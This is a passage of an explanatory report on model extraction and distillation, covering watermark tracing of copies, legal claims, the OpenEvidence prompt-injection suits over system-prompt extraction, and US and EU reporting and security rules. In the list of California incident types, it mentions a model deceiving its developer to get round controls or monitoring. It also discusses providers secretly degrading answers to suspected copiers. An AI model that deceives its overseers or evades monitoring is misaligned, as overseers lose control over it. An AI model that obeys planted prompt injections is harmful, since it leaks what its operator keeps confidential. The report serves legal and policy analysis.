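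| Published text only | Run the ordinary detector on the text | About 80% of texts flagged, with a special mark |

None of these tests can trace a copier who uses the teacher only to grade a student's attempts, because no marked words reach the student. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking the scores instead. The grader secretly adds or subtracts 5% of the maximum score depending on whether an answer shows certain habits that don't affect correctness, such as solving a geometry problem with coordinates. Students trained on these scores picked up the habits, and the paper's test identified all eight marked students and none of 40 unrelated models. But honest customers who use the model as a grader would receive the same biased scores, and a company that sells grading would have to decide whether it could justify that.

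### What a positive result shows

A valid positive result shows that the suspected model's outputs depend on the provider's key. The usual explanation is that the model learned from text marked with that key. This supports the claim that the rival trained on the provider's answers, which is one part of an accusation of copying. The result does not show that the rival collected the answers, that anyone broke the provider's terms, or how much the answers improved the model.

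Marked text can reach a developer in several ways without any wrongdoing on the developer's part. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that communications teams who use Claude to tidy or translate press releases could add its watermark to them. A developer who gathers text from the web will then collect the marked text. Sander and colleagues noted in 2024 that people hired to write training examples had used ChatGPT, so a developer who pays for human writing may receive a model's output. Other developers buy data from resellers without knowing where it came from. A hostile party could also plant marked text where a rival is likely to collect it.

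A small amount of marked text can be enough to leave a trace. The marked 5% in the 2024 experiment came to 700,000 tokens, which the invented company sells in 30 seconds. The same amount would probably leave no detectable trace in a much larger training set, where it would be a tiny share, but customers' published work could add up to far more than 700,000 tokens.

A test on open weights can detect marked text when it makes up 5% of the training data, while the API test found nothing at 10%. The open-weights test is therefore more likely to flag a rival that collected marked text by accident. If those results hold for larger models, a positive result through an API is better evidence that the rival relied heavily on marked text. A trace confined to the provider's speciality also suggests deliberate collection, while one spread over all kinds of writing looks more like accidental collection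 from the web.

Accidental exposure limits how far a positive result can raise the odds against a suspect. Suppose the test catches half of all models that learned from marked text, and the invented company thinks one innocent rival in five has learned from such text by accident. A positive result then has a probability of 50% for a copier and about 10% for an innocent rival, so it multiplies the odds by five. In the earlier attribution example, this would raise the odds against rival X from 150 to 19 (89%) to 750 to 19 (97.5%). A p-value of one in a billion would give the same answer, because the remaining doubt is about how the marked text got into the rival's training data.

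The company could reduce that doubt by giving accounts under investigation a separate key. If that key's mark turned up in a rival's model, the text must have come from those accounts, which would rule out other customers' press releases as the source. A distortion-free mark does not make the answers worse, so using it on a wrongly suspected customer would do much less harm than sending them altered responses. However, the mark would carry information about its source, and the company would have to tell customers so in its terms. Anthropic promises that Claude's mark carries no such information. The company also could not use many keys. If it changed keys every month and a copier collected evenly over a year, each key would mark about 8% of the data, too little for the API test.

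### Why a label may be a poor tracer

A watermark that labels AI text should appear in everything the model writes. But as marked text spreads, more models that aren't copies will be trained on some of it, so traces of the watermark in a suspected copy become weaker evidence of extraction. A watermark meant only for tracing copies would go into fewer answers.

The two purposes also favour different windows. SynthID-Text and textGrain use four preceding tokens, according to Dao and colleagues. Long windows seldom repeat, so an unlucky key is less likely to produce false matches in ordinary writing. A short window is better for tracing, as the fall from 79% to 45% in the API test shows. Chang and colleagues still detected 78% of 50 student models trained on text with a SynthID mark, using a three-token window and a 0.1% false-positive rate. So someone could plausibly trace Claude's mark under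 favourable conditions, but Anthropic has not published its settings, and nobody has reported such a test.

A watermark used as a label is useful only if outsiders can check it. Anthropic already offers its detector to regulators, journalists, researchers and some businesses, and plans to widen access. Wide access is a weakness when the watermark is used for tracing, because a copier with access to the detector would learn which of its data carried the mark. The provider would have to vet the detector's users and watch for anyone who submits training data in bulk.

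Watermarks are also weakest on some of the outputs that copiers want most, such as code and short grades. Detectors can also flag unmarked text by mistake. Google's researchers built a SynthID-Text detector that is trained to recognise watermarked text, with a threshold set on a sample of unmarked text. Dao and colleagues set that threshold on web pages for a 1% false-positive rate, then tested the detector on unmarked program code. All 1,000 keys failed to hold that rate, and the average key flagged more than a third of the code. Google and Anthropic have not said exactly which detector they use. A company that wants to test a rival's coding model should use the simpler SynthID score, which has a theoretical p-value, and check it on unmarked code first.

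### Keeping the key

Anyone who holds the key can read and forge the watermark. A leaked key would let someone produce text that appears to come from the provider, or train a model that appears to be a copy. After a leak, the provider can rely only on evidence that it can show predates the leak.

The key is hard to guard because the model uses it to generate every token, so it has to be usable wherever the model runs, including on cloud partners' machines. The provider can keep it in protected hardware or in a separate service that returns only the numbers for each window, so that engineers and partners never see the key. Detection should run as another service with its own list of authorised users and a log of every request. Without that log, nobody could later establish how many models the provider had tested before getting a positive result.

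The provider also needs to prove that it chose the key before it saw the suspect's model. Someone who tried 1,000 random keys on an innocent model would expect about one of them to give a p-value of 0.1% or lower. When the provider starts using a key, it can deposit a hash of the key, which does not reveal the key itself, with an outside party such as a notary. If the provider later discloses the key to an independent examiner, the examiner can recompute the hash and check that it matches. The examiner should also run the test, using decoy keys and known innocent models, so that the result does not depend on the provider's word.

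The provider should keep retired keys, because a rival may release a model a year or more after collecting the answers. It should store each key with the dates of its use, the models and interfaces that used it, and the exact version of the watermarking software. It also needs to keep the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If a later version split the same sentence differently, the windows would change and a test with the old key would not detect the watermark.

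## What the law offers against the maker of a copy

Evidence that a rival trained on a provider's answers is not enough to give the provider a legal case. No US statute specifically forbids model extraction, so the provider has to rely on laws written for other wrongs. The table sets out the four main claims.

| Claim | What the provider must prove | Useful evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
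| Breach of terms | The copier accepted valid terms, broke them and caused a loss | Sign-up records and the version of the terms accepted | The terms bind only whoever accepted them |
| Trade secrets | The information was secret, valuable and reasonably protected, and the copier got it by improper means | False identities, attempts to expose hidden reasoning | The provider sells the answers |
| Computer misuse | The copier entered without permission and caused at least $5,000 of loss in a year | Stolen credentials, ban notices, investigation costs | Customers have permission to send requests |
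| Copyright | The provider owns original expression and the copier copied it | Human-written passages in the answers | The answers may have no author |

The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a Washington think tank, thinks existing computer-fraud and trade-secret laws are probably not enough against coordinated, state-linked extraction. A company copied by a domestic competitor has better prospects, because it can find the defendant and collect any money the court awards.

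### Breach of terms

The leading developers' terms forbid customers from using a model's answers to build competing models. A copier who opened an account accepted those terms, but one who bought access through a reseller may never have seen them. In that case, the developer can sue the reseller for breach of contract, or sue the copier for tortious interference, which means causing the reseller to break its contract. Thomson Reuters made that claim against ROSS Intelligence, a legal-search company whose contractors used Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database.

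Proving the loss is harder. The invented company would have to show that the copy, rather than ordinary competition, cost it the $438,000 estimated earlier. Its own terms might also limit what it can recover, because many software contracts cap each side's liability at the fees paid in the past year. The copier paid $11,000 for its queries, so such a cap would limit the company to 2.5% of its loss. The company can avoid this by excluding extraction from the cap.

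The copier may also argue that federal copyright law overrides the contract. In X Corp. v. Bright Data (2024), a federal judge in California dismissed claims over the scraping of public posts, partly because X was trying to control the copying of material it did not own. But in ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), an appeals court enforced a licence that restricted the use of telephone listings, which copyright did not protect. A dispute over a paid API looks more like ProCD, since the customer accepts terms to get the model's answers. The result may still depend on where the provider sues.

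### Trade secrets

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a company sue someone who acquires its secrets by improper means, such as theft or misrepresentation. Reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it functions, is not improper under the Act. A copier will argue that training a student model on purchased answers is reverse engineering.

The provider also has to identify the secret. The model's weights qualify, but the copier never obtains them, and the provider sells the model's answers to any customer. The law firm Mayer Brown points out that an AI system is designed to respond to requests, and that this can be exploited to extract confidential information. Hidden reasoning traces are the best candidate because the provider withholds them from every customer.

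Compulife v. Newman is the most helpful precedent for a provider that objects to mass collection of its answers. Compulife let the public look up life-insurance quotes on its website. Someone working for a competitor used software to collect every possible quote for two postal codes, more than 43 million. In 2020 the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit held that the collection could be improper even though each quote was public, because no human could have gathered so many by hand. In 2024 the court upheld judgment for Compulife on the trade-secret claim.

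Model extraction differs from the copying in Compulife in two ways. Compulife had a finished database, and collecting enough quotes reproduced part of it, whereas a language model generates each answer on request. Compulife also expected people to look up quotes by hand, while providers build APIs for software to use. The invented company's average customer already sends 500 requests a day, so volume alone is unlikely to persuade a court. The provider's argument is much stronger if the copier used false identities or tricked the model into printing hidden reasoning.

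A successful trade-secret claim may be worth more than a contract claim, because the court can award the copier's unfair gain. The invented company spent $3 million on its model and the copy cost $144,200, so the copier saved about $2.86 million. But in Syntel v. TriZetto (2023), another appeals court refused to award saved development costs to an owner that, like most victims of extraction, could still use its secret and had lost only profits.

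The provider must also show misconduct by the company it sues. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that in June a judge dismissed xAI's case for the second time. xAI had accused OpenAI of encouraging new employees to bring secrets with them, but the judge held that asking a new hire about past work was not enough. That case did not involve extraction, but a rival could say that researchers of its own who ran an extraction campaign had acted alone.

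### The OpenEvidence suits

OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for doctors, brought the best-known suits over extracting information through prompts. In February 2025 it sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, and Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie. In its complaint, OpenEvidence (2025) accused them of entering its platform under false pretences and sending dozens of prompt injections (malicious instructions disguised as ordinary requests). Its claims covered trade secrets, computer misuse, breach of contract, unfair competition and violation of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

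According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a legal guide, the alleged target was the system prompt, the hidden instructions OpenEvidence gives its model. A company writes those instructions and keeps them confidential, so they fit trade-secret law better than the model's answers do. A win for OpenEvidence would therefore have helped only a little in a case about training a surrogate on those answers.

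The court never decided the claims against Pathway. Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Pathway Medical, Inc. et al* (2025) reports that Pathway asked the judge to dismiss the suit, calling it speculation intended to thwart competition. Doximity, a telehealth company that OpenEvidence was also suing, then bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence withdrew the case in October but kept the right to sue again, and planned to pursue the allegations in the Doximity suit.

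A third suit accused Veracity Health of breaking OpenEvidence's terms of service to obtain information from its product. The two companies settled within days of the Pathway withdrawal, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

That left the case against Doximity, whose engineers had allegedly posed as doctors. *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection* suggested that the case could test whether prompting a model can amount to trade-secret theft or computer fraud. Doximity also asked for dismissal. Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025) reports that by November two rivals were accusing OpenEvidence of using the courts for "deceit, harassment and defamation". A small company that sues a competitor should also budget for its own defence.

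### Computer misuse

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access allowed. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), a police officer had taken money to search a licence-plate database. The Supreme Court held that he did not break this law, because he was allowed to use the database, even though he used it for a forbidden purpose. A customer who buys a model's answers and trains another model on them can make the same argument.

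The claim is stronger against someone who enters with stolen credentials or comes back after a ban. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), an appeals court found that a company broke the law by continuing to collect data after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its network addresses. A provider should therefore send a clear notice when it bans an account for extraction. The provider can count the cost of investigating towards the $5,000 minimum, which 100 hours of analysts' time at $60 an hour would meet. Sales lost to the finished copy would probably not count.

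The Digital Millennium Copyright Act offers a related claim against people who bypass a technical lock on a copyrighted work. A system prompt written by staff may be such a work. A reasoning trace probably isn't, because a model wrote it, so someone who defeats the encryption around a trace might not violate the Act.

### Copyright and the ROSS ruling

US copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in Thaler v. Perlmutter (2025). An answer that a model writes on its own therefore has no copyright owner. A customer's prompt might contain enough creative expression to protect some of the result, but that would help the customer rather than the provider. Providers' terms also commonly give customers whatever rights exist in the answers, so a copier who obtained the answers as a customer may have a better claim to them than the provider.

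On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters in its copyright case against ROSS, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). ROSS wanted to train an AI search tool to find passages in judicial opinions that answered a legal question. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, taking many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of legal points written by Thomson Reuters' editors. The court held that 2,243 headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use, the defence that permits some copying without permission.

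ROSS argued that its users never saw the headnotes. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the court considered the purpose of the training, which was to build a tool that did the same job as Westlaw. The court called the use "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS could have written its own questions from ten million free judicial opinions, and the court did not accept convenience as an excuse. The court also noted that ROSS had tried to access Westlaw with other people's credentials, which counted against ROSS to the extent that good faith matters.

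This reasoning helps a provider whose answers contain human writing. If the invented company's specialists wrote reference notes that its model repeats, and a competitor trained on those notes to sell a substitute, the company could rely on ROSS. For answers composed by the model, the claim fails before a court considers fair use, because nobody owns them. The ruling binds federal trial courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, and ROSS's tool did not generate text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the ruling's reach almost immediately in other AI cases.

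In the United Kingdom, the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects some works that have no human author, and treats the person who made the arrangements needed to create them as the author. A model provider could claim to be that person, but so could the customer who wrote the prompt. The government has also consulted on abolishing the rule. Even if the provider owned the copyright, it would have trouble stopping a copy trained abroad, because the High Court held in Getty Images v. Stability AI (2025) that a model which does not store copyrighted works is not itself an infringing copy. The court gave Getty permission to appeal.

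### Reaching the operator

A provider can sue before it knows who ran a campaign by filing against unnamed defendants and asking the court for permission to demand records from payment firms, hosting companies and resellers. Microsoft used this method in the stolen-credentials case of December 2024. It obtained an order to seize the service's website and named several alleged members about two months later. A civil court requires only that a claim be more likely true than not, which is a lower standard than a careful provider would want before accusing anyone publicly.

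If the operator is in China, the provider has to serve the papers through an international process that can take months. If the provider wins, it must then find the operator's assets in the United States or persuade a Chinese court to enforce the judgment, which few American companies have managed. An order against American companies that host or sell the copy may be more useful than an award of money.

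The invented company may spend more on a lawsuit than it recovers. Suppose a case costs $1 million to take to trial, the company has a 40% chance of winning, and it expects to collect half of any award. Its expected recovery on a $438,000 loss is 0.4 × 0.5 × $438,000, or about $88,000. A letter demanding that the competitor stop, backed by well-preserved logs, would cost far less and might lead to a settlement.

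### Government action

Congress is considering a bill aimed at foreign copiers, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version a week later by 43 votes to none, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. It had not become law by 15 November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged Congress to pass it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it is enacted first, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill.

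Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains how the bill would work. The government would have 180 days to identify the foreign entities that had extracted American models and the networks that supplied them with fraudulent accounts. It would publish a list of attackers and report to Congress for three years. A committee of officials would then vote on whether to add each attacker to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American goods and technology to named organisations. The president could also choose to freeze an attacker's American assets and prohibit transactions with it. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that carrying out the bill would cost $35 million by 2031.

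FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says it would close a loophole through which Chinese companies avoid chip export controls by distilling American models instead of training their own. None of the measures would compensate the company whose model was copied or do anything about a domestic competitor, which is the more likely threat to a specialised company.

The government already has the power to impose both kinds of restriction. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. It had listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping China's military, and Anthropic later accused Zhipu of distilling American models. Listing alone therefore seems unlikely to stop a determined copier, which needs only accounts and a way to pay. Uren expects Chinese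 laboratories to work around the government's measures because the technology is so valuable to them, and regrets that the White House's April memo did not mention tighter controls on chips.

Freezing a copier's assets would have a greater effect, but it would also disrupt more of the businesses around it. Just Security warns that it could interrupt payments, hosting and licences, and raise difficult questions for American companies that have built products on Chinese models with downloadable weights. Cloud providers would have to screen customers for links to sanctioned companies.

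Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, describes a less punitive proposal, an October bill under which NIST, the US standards agency, would develop guidance on countering these campaigns. A smaller provider might find such guidance more useful than sanctions.

### Whether the law should restrict distillation

Stronger rights could make ordinary research riskier. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers originally proposed training on reasoning traces as a more efficient way to train models. Universities and small companies still distil models for that reason. The Center for Data Innovation supports action against large-scale extraction but wants H.R. 8283 changed so that it does not discourage legitimate research. A researcher who trains a small model on a few thousand answers may not know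 whether a provider would object, and could abandon the work for fear of a lawsuit.

Critics also object to terms that forbid customers from building competing models. A software company that uses a model to write code may later want to build its own coding model, and a broad clause could prevent it. US competition law usually lets a company choose its terms. Customers who dislike them can buy elsewhere, but that option means less if every leading developer uses the same clause.

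The law has allowed this kind of copying in other industries. In Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft Boats (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that stopped boatbuilders from using a competitor's hull as a mould. Federal patent law left unpatented designs free to copy, and a state could not forbid it. Distillation similarly uses a finished product to shape a rival one.

Critics accuse developers of hypocrisy for training their models on other people's work, often without permission. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, accusing it of collecting users' posts in breach of the site's terms. Anthropic makes a similar complaint about those who copy its models. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, describes questions about who ultimately owns the data in AI systems as fraught. A developer that has defended learning from text as fair use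 in one court will find it awkward to argue in another that learning from its model's text is theft.

Developers reply that they object to fraud and unauthorised copying, not to distillation itself, which OpenAI and Google offer to their own customers. They also say that learning from a wide range of writing to make something new is different from copying a product to replace it. They add that extraction lets competitors avoid the cost of research, and that copies often lose the original's safety training. Hartman and colleagues cite two studies for this last point.

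The reply about fraud is convincing, but it justifies enforcing laws against fraud, which would not affect honest researchers. ROSS gives some support to the distinction between making something new and making a substitute, though authors and publishers can use the same reasoning against developers whose models compete with their work. The argument about research costs is the best reason for a new right, but it depends on how much copying reduces investment, which nobody has measured.

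If Congress decided that models need protection, it could create a short, narrow right, as it did for boats in 1998, when it gave original hull designs ten years of protection. A right for models would probably need an exception for research and a shorter term, since models go out of date faster than hulls. The law would also have to define a copy, which is harder for models. Comparing two hulls is fairly simple, but a student model may take 5% of its training data from one teacher and the rest from hundreds of other sources.

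## What regulators can ask of the organisation whose model was copied

A provider that discovers an extraction campaign may have to report it to a regulator. This usually depends on whether copying a model from its answers counts as a security incident when nobody took the weights or broke into a system. It generally does not under the main AI safety laws in the United States and the European Union. Data-protection and securities laws define incidents more broadly, so they can cover some campaigns.

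### Incident reports in three American states

California, New York and Illinois require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", which the three states define in almost the same words. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
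- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve the model itself helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

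Ordinary extraction fits none of these. The closest case is an attack that calculates weights from a model's answers, as Carlini's team did with the last layer of two OpenAI models. A regulator could call that unauthorised access to weights, but it would be reportable only if someone died or was injured as a result. The same condition applies to the theft of a complete weight file. This limit was deliberate, since amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

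| Law | In force | Deadline | Report goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred | Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |

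The New York deadline comes from the State Senate's *S. 8828*, and the Illinois deadline comes from the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The laws cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The invented company spent $3 million on its model. If each chip costs $3 an hour and does 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, that would buy at most 1.4 × 10²⁴ calculations, about a seventieth of the threshold. But if a company starts from a downloaded model, the calculations used to train that model count too, so the company should check how many there were before assuming that it is exempt.

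California and New York also require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, from the dates in the table. Illinois does so from January 2028, when it also starts requiring annual independent audits. The framework must describe how the developer secures "unreleased model weights", but it need not mention copying a model through its answers. If a developer does include its defences against extraction, it has to follow them. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to comply with its own framework and $3 million for each later one.

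*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a federal definition of what developers must report. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, three of its four triggers require no harm, and developers would have 72 hours to report. The theft of weights would then be reportable before it caused any harm. Distillation would still fall outside the definition, although recovering even one layer of a model might fall within it. Like the distillation bill in the previous section, the FRONTIER Act will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress enacts it first.

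### Whether a surrogate counts as a frontier model

New York briefly had a law that mentioned distillation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), signed that December, treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the compute used to train it cost more than $5 million. But the Act's duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models, so a newcomer that distilled a single $6 million model would have been exempt.

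The original developer would have had more obligations. It would have had to assess whether someone could use its model to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have had to report "unauthorized use" within 72 hours if the use gave demonstrable evidence of such an increase. A large campaign that used fraudulent accounts to extract the model's hacking skills might have required such a report.

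None of this took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York replaced the text in March 2026, dropping the distillation clause and the duty to report unauthorised use. All three states now define a frontier model by computing alone. Suppose a copier fine-tunes a downloaded model with 70 billion weights that its maker trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴, calculations, and the fine-tuning adds 6.3 × 10²⁰. The total is one-sixteenth of the threshold. The definitions do not mention the computing used to train the teacher, so the surrogate would probably fall outside them even if it had learned dangerous skills from a much larger model.

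If a surrogate did cross the threshold, the duties would fall on whoever trained it. The original provider would not have to publish a framework for the copy or report its incidents.

A computing threshold lets developers tell in advance whether the law applies to them, while a broad distillation clause could burden companies that distil with permission. But distillation can produce capable models without much computing, so the threshold is least reliable for models made by copying. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from January 2027, which gives the state a regular chance to reconsider the threshold.

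The European Union's AI Act goes a little further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and so needs extra safeguards, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble, this total includes the computing used to generate synthetic training data. That rarely adds much. Generating a token takes about two calculations per weight, so a teacher with 200 billion weights would need 1.6 × 10²³ calculations to write 400 billion tokens, the top of Lambert's estimate for the campaigns reported in February. That is under 2% of the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities, which makes it easier to bring a strong surrogate under the rules.

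A copier that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must also publish a summary of its training data. The Commission's template for the summary has a field for the models that generated any synthetic data. A dishonest copier may leave out the model it copied, but a false summary would give the Commission a reason to investigate, whether or not the original provider could sue.

### Security duties under the EU AI Act

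The Act applies to providers that offer AI systems or general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It has separate security rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, mark students' work or serve as safety components in medical devices. Article 15 requires them to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Extraction alters none of these, but the Article also calls for measures against "confidentiality attacks" where appropriate. Security researchers commonly include model extraction in that category, so this is the clearest basis in the Act for expecting a provider to defend against copying. No court has ruled on whether such a defence is "appropriate". A provider could argue that copying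 harms its sales rather than the people the Act protects. A regulator could answer that a copy of an applicant-screening system lets people practise until they find applications that pass.

Under the amended Act, providers have until 2 December 2027 to prepare for the rules on stand-alone high-risk systems, and until 2 August 2028 for those on systems built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 15 requires providers to protect these systems against attacks, but not to tell anyone when an attack happens.

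Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks it poses. This has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The preamble mentions protection against "model theft" but doesn't specify whether that includes copying a model through its answers. Including it makes sense if a copy would spread the same dangerous abilities with weaker safeguards, though the Act's examples of protection, which include securing weights, servers and data sets, fit a narrower reading.

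The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, does not settle this. Its safety and security chapter also refers to model theft, but most of its detailed measures protect stored weights. It exempts models less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download. A provider that has signed the Code should at least consider extraction in its risk assessment and record why it did or did not act.

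The monitoring described earlier could also help a provider comply. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, the Commission's AI Office told signatories in July that analysing how people use a model can form part of the monitoring the Code requires after release. The AI Office did not say that providers must look for copiers. But a provider that discovers from its logs a campaign to collect instructions for cyberattacks has evidence about systemic risk, which it would find hard to justify leaving out of its assessment.

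The Act's reporting duties depend on harm. A "serious incident" is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems will generally have 15 days to report one, but ten after a death and two after a disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the exfiltration of weights. An extraction campaign that used stolen credentials or broke into a server could qualify. A campaign that bought ordinary answers through false accounts would be much harder to include, because the provider still has its model and its systems worked as designed.

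### The duty to mark AI-generated content

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can detect, with exceptions such as tools that only help with standard editing. Deployers have a separate duty to label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. These rules took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026). Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking output.

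A provider that fails to mark its output can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small companies, the Act uses the lower figure. The invented company's maximum fine would therefore be 3% of its $7.3 million turnover, or $219,000.

Providers can sign a separate code of practice on how to meet this duty. Android Authority's *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta had agreed to do so by August. Anthropic watermarks text and also attaches signed origin information to some types of image file.

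A mark complies with Article 50 if software can use it to recognise the output as artificial. The mark does not have to identify the customer who received the output, help in a test of a rival's model or survive in another model trained on the output. Information attached to an image file, for example, is lost if a copier trains only on the pixels. Nor does Article 50 require a provider to trace copies by testing other companies' models, or to keep old keys for such tests.

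The maker of a surrogate must mark the system's output if it offers the system in the EU. Any faint trace of the teacher's watermark would not be enough, because the Act requires marks to be effective and reliable as far as technically feasible. The original provider's detector would not help either. Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) points out that a check with Claude's key cannot show whether a different AI wrote a passage.

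### Data protection when requests are logged and shared

An extraction campaign that is not an incident under AI law may still be a personal data breach. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines this as a breach of security that leads, among other things, to the unauthorised disclosure of personal data. Ordinary extraction rarely discloses personal data, but if the invented company had trained its model on customers' documents and the copier's prompts drew out patients' names, the company should treat this as a probable breach. It would be risky for the company to argue that the model answered as designed and nobody breached its security, because a provider is also responsible for securing the personal data in its training set.

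The company must tell the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If it was handling the data on a customer's behalf, it must instead tell the customer without undue delay, and the customer makes the report. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a 96-hour limit and a duty to report only high-risk breaches, so a company should check the current rule. Tech Jacks Solutions compares these deadlines with the 72 hours that the states allow for AI incidents, but the two deadlines start from different events, so a company may have to report a data breach even if it has had no AI incident.

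Monitoring creates duties even if nothing leaks. A provider normally handles prompts on its customers' instructions. When it analyses them for signs of copying, it is probably acting for its own purposes, which makes it directly responsible for having a legal ground, informing people and deleting the data on time. People can also ask the provider for the personal data it holds about them, including records of why it flagged their account. The provider can withhold details that would reveal how its detector works, but it can't refuse every request on that basis.

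European law also restricts decisions made entirely by software if they significantly affect a person. A self-employed developer who loses access to a model their business depends on could argue that an automatic suspension is such a decision. In SCHUFA (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a provider that shared a score for suspected copying could be responsible if other providers closed accounts because of it. No court has yet applied the ruling to extraction. The provider can reduce the risk by sharing facts instead of scores and by having a person review each suspension.

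### Consumer law when answers are secretly altered

A company whose model was copied can itself be investigated for altered responses, the deliberately degraded answers discussed earlier. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive and unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that harm.

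A customer who pays for accurate answers but unknowingly receives wrong ones has a good argument under both tests. The customer can't easily avoid the harm because the method depends on them not noticing. The provider could reply that its terms warned of reduced service, that it altered answers only where the evidence was strong, and that copiers would otherwise go unpunished. A clear warning might defeat a claim of deception if the provider only shortened its explanations, but it would be a weak defence if the provider gave a wrong medical dose. Advice from the NSA, CISA and FBI to consider degrading answers does not exempt anyone from consumer law.

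No court has ruled on whether a provider may alter its model's responses to defend against extraction. The closest precedent may be the Federal Trade Commission's case against AT&T, which it accused of slowing the connections of customers with "unlimited" data plans without telling them properly. AT&T paid $60 million to settle in 2019. Slow connections are easier to notice than wrong answers, so a provider that secretly altered its answers could be in a weaker position than AT&T was.

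In the EU, consumer law mainly protects individuals, so a business customer would normally rely on its contract.

### Telling investors

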